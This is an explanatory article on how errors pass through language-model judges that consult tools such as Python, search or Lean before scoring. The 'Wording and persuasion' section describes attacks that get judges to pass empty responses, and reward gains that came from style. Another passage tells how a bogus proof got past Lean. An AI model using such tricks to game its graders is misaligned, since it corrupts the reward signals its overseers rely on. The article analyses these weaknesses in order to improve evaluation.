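# How errors carry through when a learned judge interprets tool output

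## What happens when a judge consults a tool before scoring?

In research on language models, a judge is a language model that reads a task and a response and produces a score or a verdict. Developers use judges when no simple program can grade the work, such as when they need to know whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether a reply is useful to the person who asked. People did this grading first, and researchers still check judges against human opinion, but people are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. Older automatic metrics count how many words a response shares with a reference answer, which helps little when many different answers would be acceptable. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe language models as a third option that can apply written criteria to open-ended work and grade large numbers of responses quickly.

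Developers use the scores to rank models, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to train. In reinforcement learning a model (the *policy*) writes several responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call a judge a generative reward model when it writes out reasoning first and its score feeds this training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the arithmetic for open-ended tasks. The judge receives a list of criteria, each with a weight $w_k$, and returns a True or False verdict $z_k$ for each one. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria over the total positive weight:

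$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, [z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

If a request has three criteria of equal weight, a response that meets two of them should earn 2/3. If the judge wrongly marks the third as True, the score rises to 1. The training algorithm uses that score regardless of how the judge reached it.

A judge that sees only the text can fail for several predictable reasons. The evidence may be in files, database records or the results of running code, which You et al. mention and which a transcript may not fully capture. The verdict may also depend on a fact the model never learned. In other cases the text contains everything needed, but the model can't compute the answer reliably, and counting is the plainest example. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the frontier model claude-fable-5 counts items exactly up to a length of 317, apart from a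 few slips, and then fails within a narrow band. The separator also matters, as one frontier model gets to 89 when commas separate the items but only to 19 when section signs do.

A judge can consult a code interpreter, a calculator, a search engine or a database before scoring. You et al. reviewed 34 tool-using judges by hand and found that code execution and search were the most common tools. An *agentic judge* calls tools over several turns and can inspect the environment where the work was done.

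### One poem, five steps

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. A judge working from text alone states that the poem has 392 words and passes it. A second judge writes a short Python script to count the words, gets 321, and fails the poem.

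The second judge got there through five steps, and an error can enter at each.

It had to choose and write the call. In the fuller version of the example, the judge settles by reading that the text is in verse and on topic, and sends only the length to Python. The script splits the poem wherever there is white space and counts the pieces. That is one definition of a word among several: a title counts, a free-standing dash counts, and "sun-warmed" counts once. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) uses the same rule to test thirteen models on exact word counts, and leaves headings and formatting marks in the total. None of this matters for a poem of 321 words. It could decide the case for one of 348. The script also contains the poem itself, which the judge has to copy out, and a dropped stanza would produce a wrong count with no error message. (As printed in the paper, the script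 lacks a closing bracket and would not run at all. Presumably that is a typo in a figure, but it is a fair specimen of what can go wrong here.)

Then the tool runs. Python will count the same string the same way every time, but a search engine's results can vary because it returns whatever people have put on the web.

Next the judge reads the output, turning "321" into the statement that the poem has 321 words and that this is fewer than 350. There is little to get wrong with one number, but the judge can more easily misread a test log of several hundred lines.

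The judge then has to decide how much to lower the score for a poem that is in verse and on topic but 29 words short. Xu and colleagues' instructions for scoring a single response define only a 10 and a 1, and leave everything between to the judge.

Finally, the judge records the verdict, usually as a number or letter between markers that a program can find. A judge can still write a different letter from the one its reasoning reached, or write a verdict that the program can't parse. Xu and colleagues give no reward for unparseable verdicts in training.

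A second example from Xu and colleagues shows that a judge's verdict can contradict its own counts. Two letters to a friend must each be in capitals and contain the letter O at least 40 times. Their trained judge runs a script, gets 58 and 60, finds that the second letter isn't all in capitals, and prefers the first. The untrained model Qwen3-8B, with no script, lists partial counts for the first letter that add up to 26, gives the total as 23, and finds 20 in the second. It then prefers the second letter for containing more Os. A tool would have corrected the counts, but it is less clear that correct counts would have changed the verdict.

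Some evidence suggests that these steps fail separately. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested agents, which use tools to do a task instead of grading one, on questions where the tool's answer contradicts what a model would probably remember. Overall, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B performed similarly, using tools cleanly in 65 and 63 percent of cases. But the Llama model called the tool and then ignored the result in 11 percent of cases, against 5 percent for the Qwen model, which more often failed to call the tool.

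### Names for the errors

Three of the possible errors need names, because they call for different remedies.

- *Misreading* happens at the reading step: the judge's account of the tool output is wrong. The script prints 321 and the judge writes that the poem passes the 350 mark.
- *Overruling* happens at the weighing step: the judge's account is right, but its verdict goes against the output. The judge writes that 321 is too few and passes the poem anyway, perhaps because the verse is good.
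- *Adoption* starts earlier, with a tool output that is wrong, and the judge accepts it. The poem really has 380 words, the script lost a stanza, and the judge fails the poem on the strength of the 321.

The last two trade off against each other. A judge that always defers to the tool never overrules a correct result, but it adopts every false one. The extreme case is a *hard gate*, a fixed rule that turns the tool output into a verdict the judge cannot change.

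A judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can make two kinds of error. Its *false positive rate* is the share of bad responses it passes, and its *false negative rate* is the share of good responses it fails. Suppose a judge grades 100 poems that are too short and 100 that are long enough. If it passes 12 of the short ones and fails 5 of the others, its false positive rate is 12 percent and its false negative rate is 5 percent. The text-only judge that put the eucalyptus poem at 392 words produced a false positive.

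Published results for tool-using judges mostly report how often the judge ranks the better of two responses first. That figure doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or harsh, or which step failed.

### Themis: a trained sequence ending in a number

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) presents Themis, an early system of this kind. Themis is the open model Vicuna-7B, trained to work through a fixed sequence: a thought (whether this case needs a tool), an action (the tool call), an observation (what the tool returned), a rationale that sums up the evidence, and a reward. The first four are text, but the reward is a single number from an extra layer on top of the network. A person can therefore check whether the rationale matches the observation, but can't see how the rationale became the score.

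On Li and colleagues' own test set, Themis with a mixture of tools ranked the better answer first in 93.3 percent of cases, compared with 75.6 percent for the same base model trained as an ordinary reward model without tools. Translation improved most, from 33.7 to 90.9 percent. Arithmetic had little room to improve and rose from 94.2 to 98.1. In the Google search category, accuracy fell from 72.4 to 64.9. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the category's training data, which came from varied sources including Reddit. Search itself may not be the cause, because a version trained on search alone improved from 65.1 to 76.1.

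Li and colleagues also altered the tool's output. For a question about the weather in New York on a given day, they changed the observation from "Sunny" to "Raining", which turned the good answer into a bad one. Accuracy across such cases dropped only marginally, so the judge's scores were following the altered observation. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one when the tool is reliable. If the tool had reported rain on a sunny day, the same behaviour would have led the judge to adopt the tool's error.

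Themis has not generalized well to other data. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) report that it scored 48.0 to 49.5 percent on their data, where random guessing would score 50. They acknowledge that their set-up may be at fault, and note that Themis's code tool needs unit tests, which their data lacked. In a later test by You et al. on three standard benchmarks, Themis scored 52.0, 50.2 and 51.1 percent.

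### Findeis and colleagues: fixed scaffolding around an untrained judge

Findeis and colleagues, by contrast, trained nothing for their system. A language model first answers set questions about each response, such as whether it might benefit from running code. These answers determine which tools to run from a fact checker based on web search, a code checker and a maths checker. The model then receives both responses with all the tool results and picks one response. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

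The code checker can write tests, run them several times and draw a conclusion, but it passes on only the conclusion for the final decision. The fact checker likewise uses a language model to decide whether the search results support a claim. Much of the interpretation therefore happens inside the tools, before the final judge sees anything, and a misreading at that stage looks to the judge like a tool result.

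The gains were large in places:

- On long factual answers with planted errors, agreement with the correct labels rose from 63 to 81 percent for GPT-4o with a minimal prompt. With the more elaborate ArenaHard prompt, which has the model write its own answer first, the rise was only from 78 to 80. Better instructions alone had bought most of the improvement.
- On competition-level code, the ArenaHard judge went from 38 to 72 percent. The starting point is below chance because GPT-4 wrote the wrong solutions and the judges without tools tended to prefer them, so part of the gain is the removal of a bias.
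- Maths was mixed. On a hard subset of grade-school problems the tool-using versions reached only about 56 percent, and the ArenaHard judge without tools beat them all. On another maths set, RewardMATH, tools lifted that same judge from 87.9 to 92.6.

On simple coding tasks, where judges without tools already scored above 97 percent, adding tools lowered scores by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect noise from the code-execution pipeline. That seems plausible, because a judge that is nearly always right has little room to improve and can be misled by faulty tool output.

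They also inspected 30 failures by hand, all from general tasks outside the tools' intended range. In 9, the system had picked the wrong tool. For example, given a dangerous request that a model should refuse, it fact-checked the two responses and chose the more accurate one over the refusal. In 18 of the 30, including some of the wrong-tool cases, the judge was wrong with or without tools. Giving GPT-4o the same kinds of tool without the surrounding structure did not notably improve performance on any dataset they tried, and with the ArenaHard prompt, many more of its verdicts could not be parsed.

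### TIR-Judge: learning when to run code

The poem comes from TIR-Judge, a system by Xu and colleagues. The judge reasons, runs code and reads the output, repeating this for up to three calls before it gives its verdict. Reinforcement learning trains the whole loop. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the known label, its format is valid and its code runs without error. It receives 0.1 if the verdict is right but either of the other conditions is not met, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. On safety and general-helpfulness prompts, the format counts as valid only if the judge uses no tool.

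This reward checks whether the script runs without error and whether the verdict matches the label, but not whether the script measures the right thing. If a script counts characters instead of words and the verdict still happens to match the label, the judge receives the full reward.

The results for Qwen3-8B show what the training adds when the model scores one response at a time. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the better response the higher score.

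| Test | No tool | Tool, untrained | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH) | 64.2 | 72.4 | 88.0 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 57.4 | 34.0 | 77.8 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 55.9 | 27.1 | 66.8 |
| Code (CodeJudgeBench) | 54.9 | 45.9 | 60.8 |
| General (RewardBench) | 79.2 | 78.0 | 81.4 |

Giving the untrained model a Python interpreter improved its results in maths but worsened them in every other category in the table, most of all in instruction following, the category the poem belongs to. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the base model's weak code generation. That explanation is incomplete, because by their own count about 5 percent of the untrained model's code had syntax errors and none failed while running. Most of the loss must then come from scripts that ran but checked the wrong thing, or from how the judge used the output. Ties may also contribute.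 The training reward counts equal scores as a miss, and if the benchmark scoring does too, a judge that gives both responses a 10 gets no credit, which would explain figures below 50.

Stronger models can also score worse with a tool. Gemini-2.5-Flash's score on pairwise comparisons in RewardBench fell from 93.4 to 90.1 when it got the tool. Xu and colleagues attribute such drops to the limit on turns, because the model sometimes kept calling tools until it ran out of turns without finishing.

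The last column of the table combines the effects of the tool and the training. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained a second judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with the tool did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. They report that the judge with the tool beat other text-only reasoning judges by up to 6.4 percent when scoring single responses and 7.7 percent when comparing pairs.

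The advantage of using tools is less consistent across the field. A survey by You and colleagues compares five agentic judges with three reasoning judges that have no tools. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges detect subtle errors under varying style, TIR-Judge scored 83.7 against 73.9 for the best tool-free model, but the other four agentic judges scored below all three tool-free ones. On JudgeBench, the survey lists TIR-Judge at 66.7, just behind a tool-free model at 67.7. However, Xu and colleagues' own table gives 72.0 for the version of TIR-Judge whose other two scores match the survey's, so it is unclear which model scored higher. You and colleagues caution that fixed pairs of responses only partly test how well a judge gathers evidence. They also list misinterpreted tool results among the ways a verdict can look well supported when the evidence behind it is flawed.

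## Which properties of the tool does the score keep?

The five steps of the poem example fit into one line:

$$S = J(x, y, T(c))$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ the response, $c$ the call the judge wrote, $T$ the tool, $J$ the judge and $S$ the score. For the eucalyptus poem, $x$ is the request for 350 words, $c$ is the script with the poem copied into it, $T(c)$ is 321, and $S$ is the failing score. If a judge makes several calls, $T(c)$ stands for all their outputs.

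It is tempting to think that a reliable $T$ makes $S$ reliable. That does follow in one special case. Suppose a developer writes the call before any response exists, as a template into which a program pastes the response unchanged. Suppose also that a hard gate, the rule $g$, turns the output into the score and has no other input:

$$S = g(T(c_y))$$

where $c_y$ is the template with $y$ pasted in. Take a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs, and let $g$ turn "accepted" into 1 and anything else into 0. If $S = 1$, the checker accepted the proof, and if the checker accepted it, the proof is valid. So a score of 1 guarantees a valid proof. The other guarantees carry over in much the same way. The same response always produces the same call, hence the same output and the same score. Two responses with the same output get the same score, however differently they read. Flattery in the response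 can affect the score only by changing $T$'s output, and flattery doesn't change a word count except by adding words. The rule does have to be sensible: a $g$ that returns 1 for every output is also fixed, and its scores are perfectly repeatable and worthless.

If $J$ also sees $y$, two responses with the same tool output can get different scores, and the formula doesn't limit the difference. A judge that passes every response containing the word "certainly", and otherwise follows the tool, fits $S = J(x, y, T(c))$ as well as a careful judge does. Letting $J$ choose $c$ causes a separate problem, even if $g$ is fixed. The judge can run a strict check on one response and a lax one on the next, so that both outputs are true but the two scores mean different things. In either case, the tool's guarantees don't automatically carry over to the score. They may still hold in practice because the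 judge behaves well, but the evidence for that has to come from testing the judge, not $T$.

Agentic judges normally depart from the special case in both ways. In the general definition that You and colleagues give, the judge's initial state encodes the response, each tool result updates the state, and the verdict is a function of the final state. The response therefore stays available to the judge throughout. Xu and colleagues write one turn of TIR-Judge as

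$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k)$$

where $s_{k-1}$ is everything so far, $r_k$ is a piece of reasoning, $c_k$ is code, and $I$ is the Python interpreter. The second half has an equals sign because the interpreter returns a definite result. The first half has a tilde, which means that the model draws its reasoning and code from a probability distribution.

Seven properties of tools are worth separating, because a score can lose one and keep another.

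| Property | What it means for the tool | When the score keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The output is the true answer to the call | The call asks what the task requires, and the verdict follows the answer |
| Exactness | The output separates neighbouring values, such as 349 and 350 | The score separates them wherever the task does |
| Determinism | The same call always returns the same output | The judge repeats both its call and its verdict |
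| One-sided error | The check never passes bad work, though it may fail good work | The judge never turns a fail into a pass on bad work |
| Indifference to wording | Rephrasing the same content doesn't change the output | Phrasing affects neither the call nor the verdict |
| Resistance to persuasion | Text aimed at the grader has no effect | Such text affects neither the call nor the verdict |
| Auditability | Other people can rerun the check and confirm it | A public rule leads from the output to the verdict |

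### Correctness and the question asked

A tool's output is correct only as an answer to the question in the call. The poem script counted strings separated by white space, which may not be what the user meant by "words".

The same gap exists for the strictest tool available, a proof checker. Lean is a language for writing formal mathematics, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out that the kernel certifies only the formal statement, not whether that statement captures the intended problem. They audited five collections of Lean problems, with their variants, and their automated checkers raised 4,833 findings. The variants overlap and many findings are warnings, so this count isn't an error rate, but 398 of the findings came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was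 wrong.

In one of their examples, a textbook exercise concerns a finite-dimensional space, but the Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". In Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied exactly from paper can change its meaning. Another problem contained conditions that no object could satisfy, so every conclusion about such objects was trivially true, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

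The informal problem can be wrong too. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm the formal statement. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result. Harmonic's mathematician Boris Alexeev believed that the formal statement matched the published wording, and it may well have, but that wording did not state the problem Erdős intended.

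All this can happen when people write the formal statement with care. When a language model writes it, the risk is greater. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, built a system that checks a model's explanations of program code. A language model translates the explanation into formal claims, and a logic program tests whether the claims support the conclusion. Sistla and colleagues set out two conditions for a correct explanation:

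$$\text{code} \Rightarrow \text{claims}, \qquad \text{claims} \Rightarrow \text{conclusion}$$

The system checks whether an explanation's claims are consistent with each other, but leaves checking them against the code to future work. An explanation that misdescribes the code can therefore pass if its false claims are consistent. The check still caught 6 of 8 wrong judgements about whether two programs were equivalent, and it validated the reasoning on 13 of 20 memory errors. But the logic program is exact only about what the language model extracted. You et al. call this kind of risk "upstream lock-in", where a flawed extraction or formalization limits every judgement after it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. Its precision is 84.5 percent, so about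 15 percent of what it accepts is wrong. Most of those errors presumably come from translation, since a proof checker seldom accepts an invalid proof.

(Seldom isn't never, and it depends on the settings. One Lean option lets a proof rely on compiled code, which adds the compiler to the things one has to trust. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used that option and a mismatch in a text-slicing function to get a bogus proof past Lean. The kernel itself was sound, and the Lean team has fixed the mismatch.)

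The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how people can close the gap. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately addresses whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. In the notation above, other people had fixed $c$, so Alpöge could not change the statement to fit the proof.

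The same proof shows how seeing $y$ along with the tool's result can mislead a reader. Nielsen, a critic, read the source, found that one geometric condition on the way to the theorem was defined simply as "True", and concluded that the archive contained no proof. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, confirms the observation but rejects the conclusion, because a valid derivation may include steps that contribute nothing, such as 2 = 2. To challenge the result successfully, a critic would have to show that the statement is wrong, that something bypassed the kernel, or that the checking software is faulty. A judge that receives "accepted" together with thousands of lines of strange-looking source could make the same mistake as Nielsen.

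### Exactness

Word counts put poems in a consistent order. If one poem is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. A score keeps this order if it always rises with the word count. If the task only sets a threshold of 350 words, the score doesn't need to keep the full order, and a pass mark at exactly 350 words is enough.

Judges' scores don't reliably have this kind of order. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models rate responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the ratings and the comparisons disagreed in 23.3 percent of cases. In 15.2 percent of the small groups they examined, the comparisons contradicted one another, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

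Some of the loss behind these figures comes from rounding, and finer scales recover part of it. Wang and colleagues count a disagreement when the judge gives two responses the same rating but then prefers one of them, which is bound to happen on a five-point scale. Most of the contradictions within groups also involved ties. When they asked for ratings out of 100 and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, the first figure fell to 14.9 percent. A different method of combining comparisons reduced the second to 4.4 percent.

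These judges used no tools, but a judge with an exact word count can also give scores that don't follow the order of the counts. It might give the 321-word poem a 4 and a 349-word poem a 3 because the longer one scans badly. Those scores could be fair, but nobody could recover the order of the counts from them.

### Determinism

A grading program can be fully repeatable. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes one that grades agents' computer tasks and always gives identical final states the same verdict.

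For language models, developers usually try to get the same effect by fixing the exact model version and setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable next word each time. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested whether this works by having GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, and repeating the comparison with everything held constant for a total of three runs on the same day. Between runs, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2 percent of prompts. The overall score barely changed (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100) because the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

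The rate of changed verdicts depends heavily on the judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one set of prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. Ayyagari suspects that processing requests in batches on cloud services causes small rounding differences that can tip a close choice, but did not isolate the cause. At temperature 1, where the model samples its words, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that about 14 percent of verdicts flipped for each of two judges. That is lower than Yorke's figure at temperature zero, mostly because the studies use different judges, prompts and definitions of a change.

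Two of Yorke's other results bear on judges with tools. The first is discouraging. Setups in which the judge reasoned before its verdict changed on 17.7 to 21.2 percent of prompts, against 2.0 to 7.0 percent for setups that asked for the verdict alone. A tool-using judge has to write at least a call before it decides, so it probably belongs with the less stable group, and it can write a different call each time. (The verdict-only setups are not obviously better. With the default criteria, dropping the reasoning raised the share of ties from 18.5 to 43.5 percent.)

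The judge was more likely to change its verdict in close cases. It did so on 43 percent of prompts where it had been evenly balanced, and on about 5 percent where its preference was strongest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that outputs a probability that a response meets a criterion. Over five passes, the model changed its verdict on about 3 percent of the pairs in a chemistry set, all with probabilities near 50 percent. A count of 321 against a minimum of 350 isn't a close case, so a clear tool result should make the verdict steadier, as long as the judge uses it.

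There is less direct evidence about judges that act as agents. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran an agent judge three times over the same recorded work and got success rates of 41.5, 40.4 and 41.9 percent for one of the tested models. These rates look stable, but Yorke's totals also looked stable, so the appearance may be misleading.

### One-sided error

Some checks err in only one direction. A strict comparison with an answer key may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", but it will not normally accept "0.7". Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

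The second checker replaced the rule instead of reading its output, so a judge that consults the rule should do better than 33.6 percent. How much better depends on which of the rule's verdicts the judge overturns. If the tool never passes bad work, the score's false positives are exactly the cases in which the judge turned a fail into a pass on a bad response. A judge that can only turn passes into fails therefore keeps the tool's guarantee that no bad response passes. But a developer who adds a judge to a strict checker often wants it to turn fails into passes, to rescue correct answers that the checker rejected over their format. A judge with that power keeps the guarantee only if it never passes a bad response.

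The tool may lack the property to begin with, so this is also worth checking. Gupta and Joshi mention an answer checker that accepts results off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, tend to err towards passing because a bad program can get every sample right. Learned judges can also err towards rejection. One reward model in the survey passed only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

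### Wording and persuasion

Answer checkers are often sensitive to wording. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. A judge may improve on the tool, because a language model can usually identify "one half" and "0.5" as the same number.

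A judge is itself sensitive to phrasing, though. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that trained a model against a judge of individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared, so a good part of the gain came from style. The judge's instructions also matter. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose outcomes changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than reruns alone would explain, while the overall score barely moved.

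A response can also exploit this weakness deliberately, by trying to persuade the judge. If a poem ends with "This poem is well over the minimum length", that line adds only its own eight words to a Python count. Language models are less robust. Gupta and Joshi report attacks in which the whole response was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening to a piece of reasoning. Llama-3-70B passed such responses 80.6 percent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and GPT-o1 6.0 percent. Gupta and Joshi define this type of verifier as one that compares the response with a reference answer, so these judges could pass a response with no answer in it even when they had reliable information to check it against. These are older models, and the spread between them suggests that resistance can improve a great deal, but a low pass rate in a test is still a weaker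 safeguard than a program that can't be persuaded because it doesn't interpret the text.

Search engines and fact checkers built on a language model offer no such protection.

### Auditability

Outsiders could repeat the whole check of the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides logs and digital fingerprints of the files, along with results from independently written checkers, one of which accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Schiller built it on an ordinary server in 52 hours, without needing anyone's permission.

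A judge's transcript is a weaker record. Anyone can rerun the script in it and confirm the 321. The step from 321 to the verdict is harder to check, because rerunning the judge may give a different verdict and its written reasons may not account for the decision. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that rule firmly for or against a claim when the evidence is mixed. In one condition, the judge listed the evidence on each side before giving its verdict. In most cases where it still ruled one way, it had listed evidence against its ruling, although two open-weight models did so less often (27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37). A reader of such a transcript can see that the verdict doesn't fit the evidence, but not why the judge gave it.

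The transcript is still valuable because an auditor can compare the tool output with the verdict and flag mismatches. The auditor can't do this when a judge gives only an impression of the text.

### Accuracy without a guarantee

A judge can lose all seven properties and still be right much more often than one that has to guess the word count, because accuracy is an average, while a guarantee has to hold in every case.

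Xu and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no special training as a judge, with and without a Python interpreter. Scoring one response at a time, it ranked the better response higher in 63.9 percent of pairs on an instruction-following test without the interpreter and in 73.5 percent with it. Its accuracy rose from 79.5 to 86.0 percent on maths and from 56.5 to 68.2 percent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but fell by 4 to 5 points on two code tests. Xu and colleagues also used their own trained judge to choose among several candidate answers on competition maths and a hard programming benchmark, where its choices beat those of a text-only reasoning judge by 3.9 to 6.7 points.

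Tools also help when the evidence lies outside the text. *AJ-Bench* (2026) has judges assess 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks, including web searches and work in graphical interfaces, and its tool-using judge consistently outperformed judges without tools. But *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer-use tasks and found that letting an agentic judge go back over screenshots and actions was not enough by itself to guarantee better judgments. A judge may confirm that the requested output exists but miss the one action that made the attempt unacceptable.

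## How often do judges misread a correct result?

When a tool returns a correct result, the judge still has to turn it into a statement about the response. Published failure rates at this step range from about one check in a hundred to more than one verdict in four. Most of this variation seems to come from the kind of tool output.

### Wrong verdicts on AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* provides the most direct evidence because it sorts a tool-using judge's mistakes by cause. In its search tasks, an agent finds facts on the web, such as three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States. In the data tasks, it rearranges files or edits records in Postgres, a database program. In the office tasks, it changes slides, documents and spreadsheets by clicking and typing. For the data and office tasks, *AJ-Bench* replays the recorded attempt so that the judge can inspect the environment as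 the agent left it, for example by opening a folder or clicking on a picture that should have moved. Each attempt is labeled a success or failure, and people assigned or checked most of the labels.

The developers score a judge by F1, which combines two questions: how many of its passes were deserved, and how many of the good attempts it passed. If $TP$ is the number of good attempts it passes, $FP$ the number of bad attempts it passes and $FN$ the number of good attempts it fails, then

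$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Tools raised average F1 by about 13 points for both judges, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on slides but less than 2 on the database tasks. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so adding tools helped about as much as switching to a considerably stronger model.

A lenient judge can get a fairly high F1 score because the formula doesn't count correct rejections. On the database tasks, the published error rates are consistent with 47 good attempts and 53 bad ones. A judge that passed all of them would score 64. DeepSeek scored 66 without tools and 73 with them, but with tools it still passed 57 percent of the bad attempts.

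In one domain, "deep" search tasks that take several steps to answer, browsing raised DeepSeek's false positive rate from 20.6 to 36.1 percent but lowered its false negative rate from 49.3 to 17.4 percent. On balance, browsing still helped. The false positive rate may have risen because a judge with a browser can find some support for most claims, including wrong ones.

The developers sorted DeepSeek's wrong verdicts into four groups: it called no tool when it needed one, it called the wrong tool, it misinterpreted the output, or it drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. The last two groups account for most of them. The table gives each as a percentage of the judge's wrong verdicts, first in the standard setting and then with extended reasoning.

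| Tasks | Misinterpreted output: standard | Misinterpreted output: extended | Wrong conclusion: standard | Wrong conclusion: extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 40 | 30 | 54 | 68 |
| Wide search | 57 | 55 | 31 | 34 |
| Files | 56 | 79 | 37 | 21 |
| Database | 48 | 33 | 42 | 40 |
| Spreadsheets | 60 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Documents | 67 | 83 | 33 | 17 |
| Slides | 67 | 43 | 11 | 43 |

These percentages are shares of failures, not of all judgements, and they describe one model, so they don't show that judges misread tool output up to 83 percent of the time. The 83 percent is five failures out of six, a small count because there were only 24 document attempts to judge.

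For the data tasks, the published scores are detailed enough to estimate the share of all verdicts that were wrong because the judge misinterpreted tool output. On the database tasks, this share was about 16 percent for DeepSeek, out of about 33 percent that were wrong for any reason. Extended reasoning lowered these figures to about 10 and 30 percent. On the file tasks, however, extended reasoning raised the share lost to misinterpretation from about 18 percent to 29 percent. More reasoning did not always help GPT-5-mini either, which scored higher overall at medium reasoning effort than at high.

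### What the misinterpretation category contains

Even 10 to 29 percent may overstate misreading in the strict sense, judging by the example in *AJ-Bench*. An agent had to fix a bug in VoteNet, an object-detection program. One layer of the network expected 256 input channels when it should have expected 512. The agent left that line alone and changed something irrelevant. The judge opened the right file, read hundreds of lines, and traced how data flowed around the agent's edit, but never checked the size of the faulty layer. *AJ-Bench* classifies this error as misinterpreted output, but also attributes it to missing domain knowledge and to the distraction of the agent's edit.

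In that account, the judge may have correctly reported every line it read. It overlooked the line that mattered, which is a different failure from writing that 321 is more than 350. A better file viewer wouldn't have helped, but a test that ran the repaired program might have.

The category is also hard to separate from misreadings of the instructions. In another task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge compared the files, correctly found seven pairs, and saw that one copy of each pair was still in its original place. It considered a strict reading of the instruction (move every copy) and a lenient one (keep one and move the extras), and passed the attempt on the lenient reading. The developers count this as a wrong conclusion from correct evidence, although the judge read the tool output correctly and misunderstood what the instruction required.

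A third example belongs to neither group. An agent had to find a mathematics paper and rename it "answer.html". It read 51 files and renamed none. The judge searched for the new file, found that it did not exist, and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was PASS. The developers suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before stating its verdict, or that the program collecting verdicts picked up an earlier piece of text. They list the case under failure to call tools, although the judge had called the right tool.

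This kind of loss can affect a whole experiment. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched each judge's reply for the word CORRECT before INCORRECT. Since the second word contains the first, the program recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. In the first run, a small model was scored as having 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no wrong answers on trivia questions. The researchers noticed because they had already read transcripts with wrong answers, and they fixed the program by matching whole words. An error that affected a tenth of the verdicts would have been much harder to spot.

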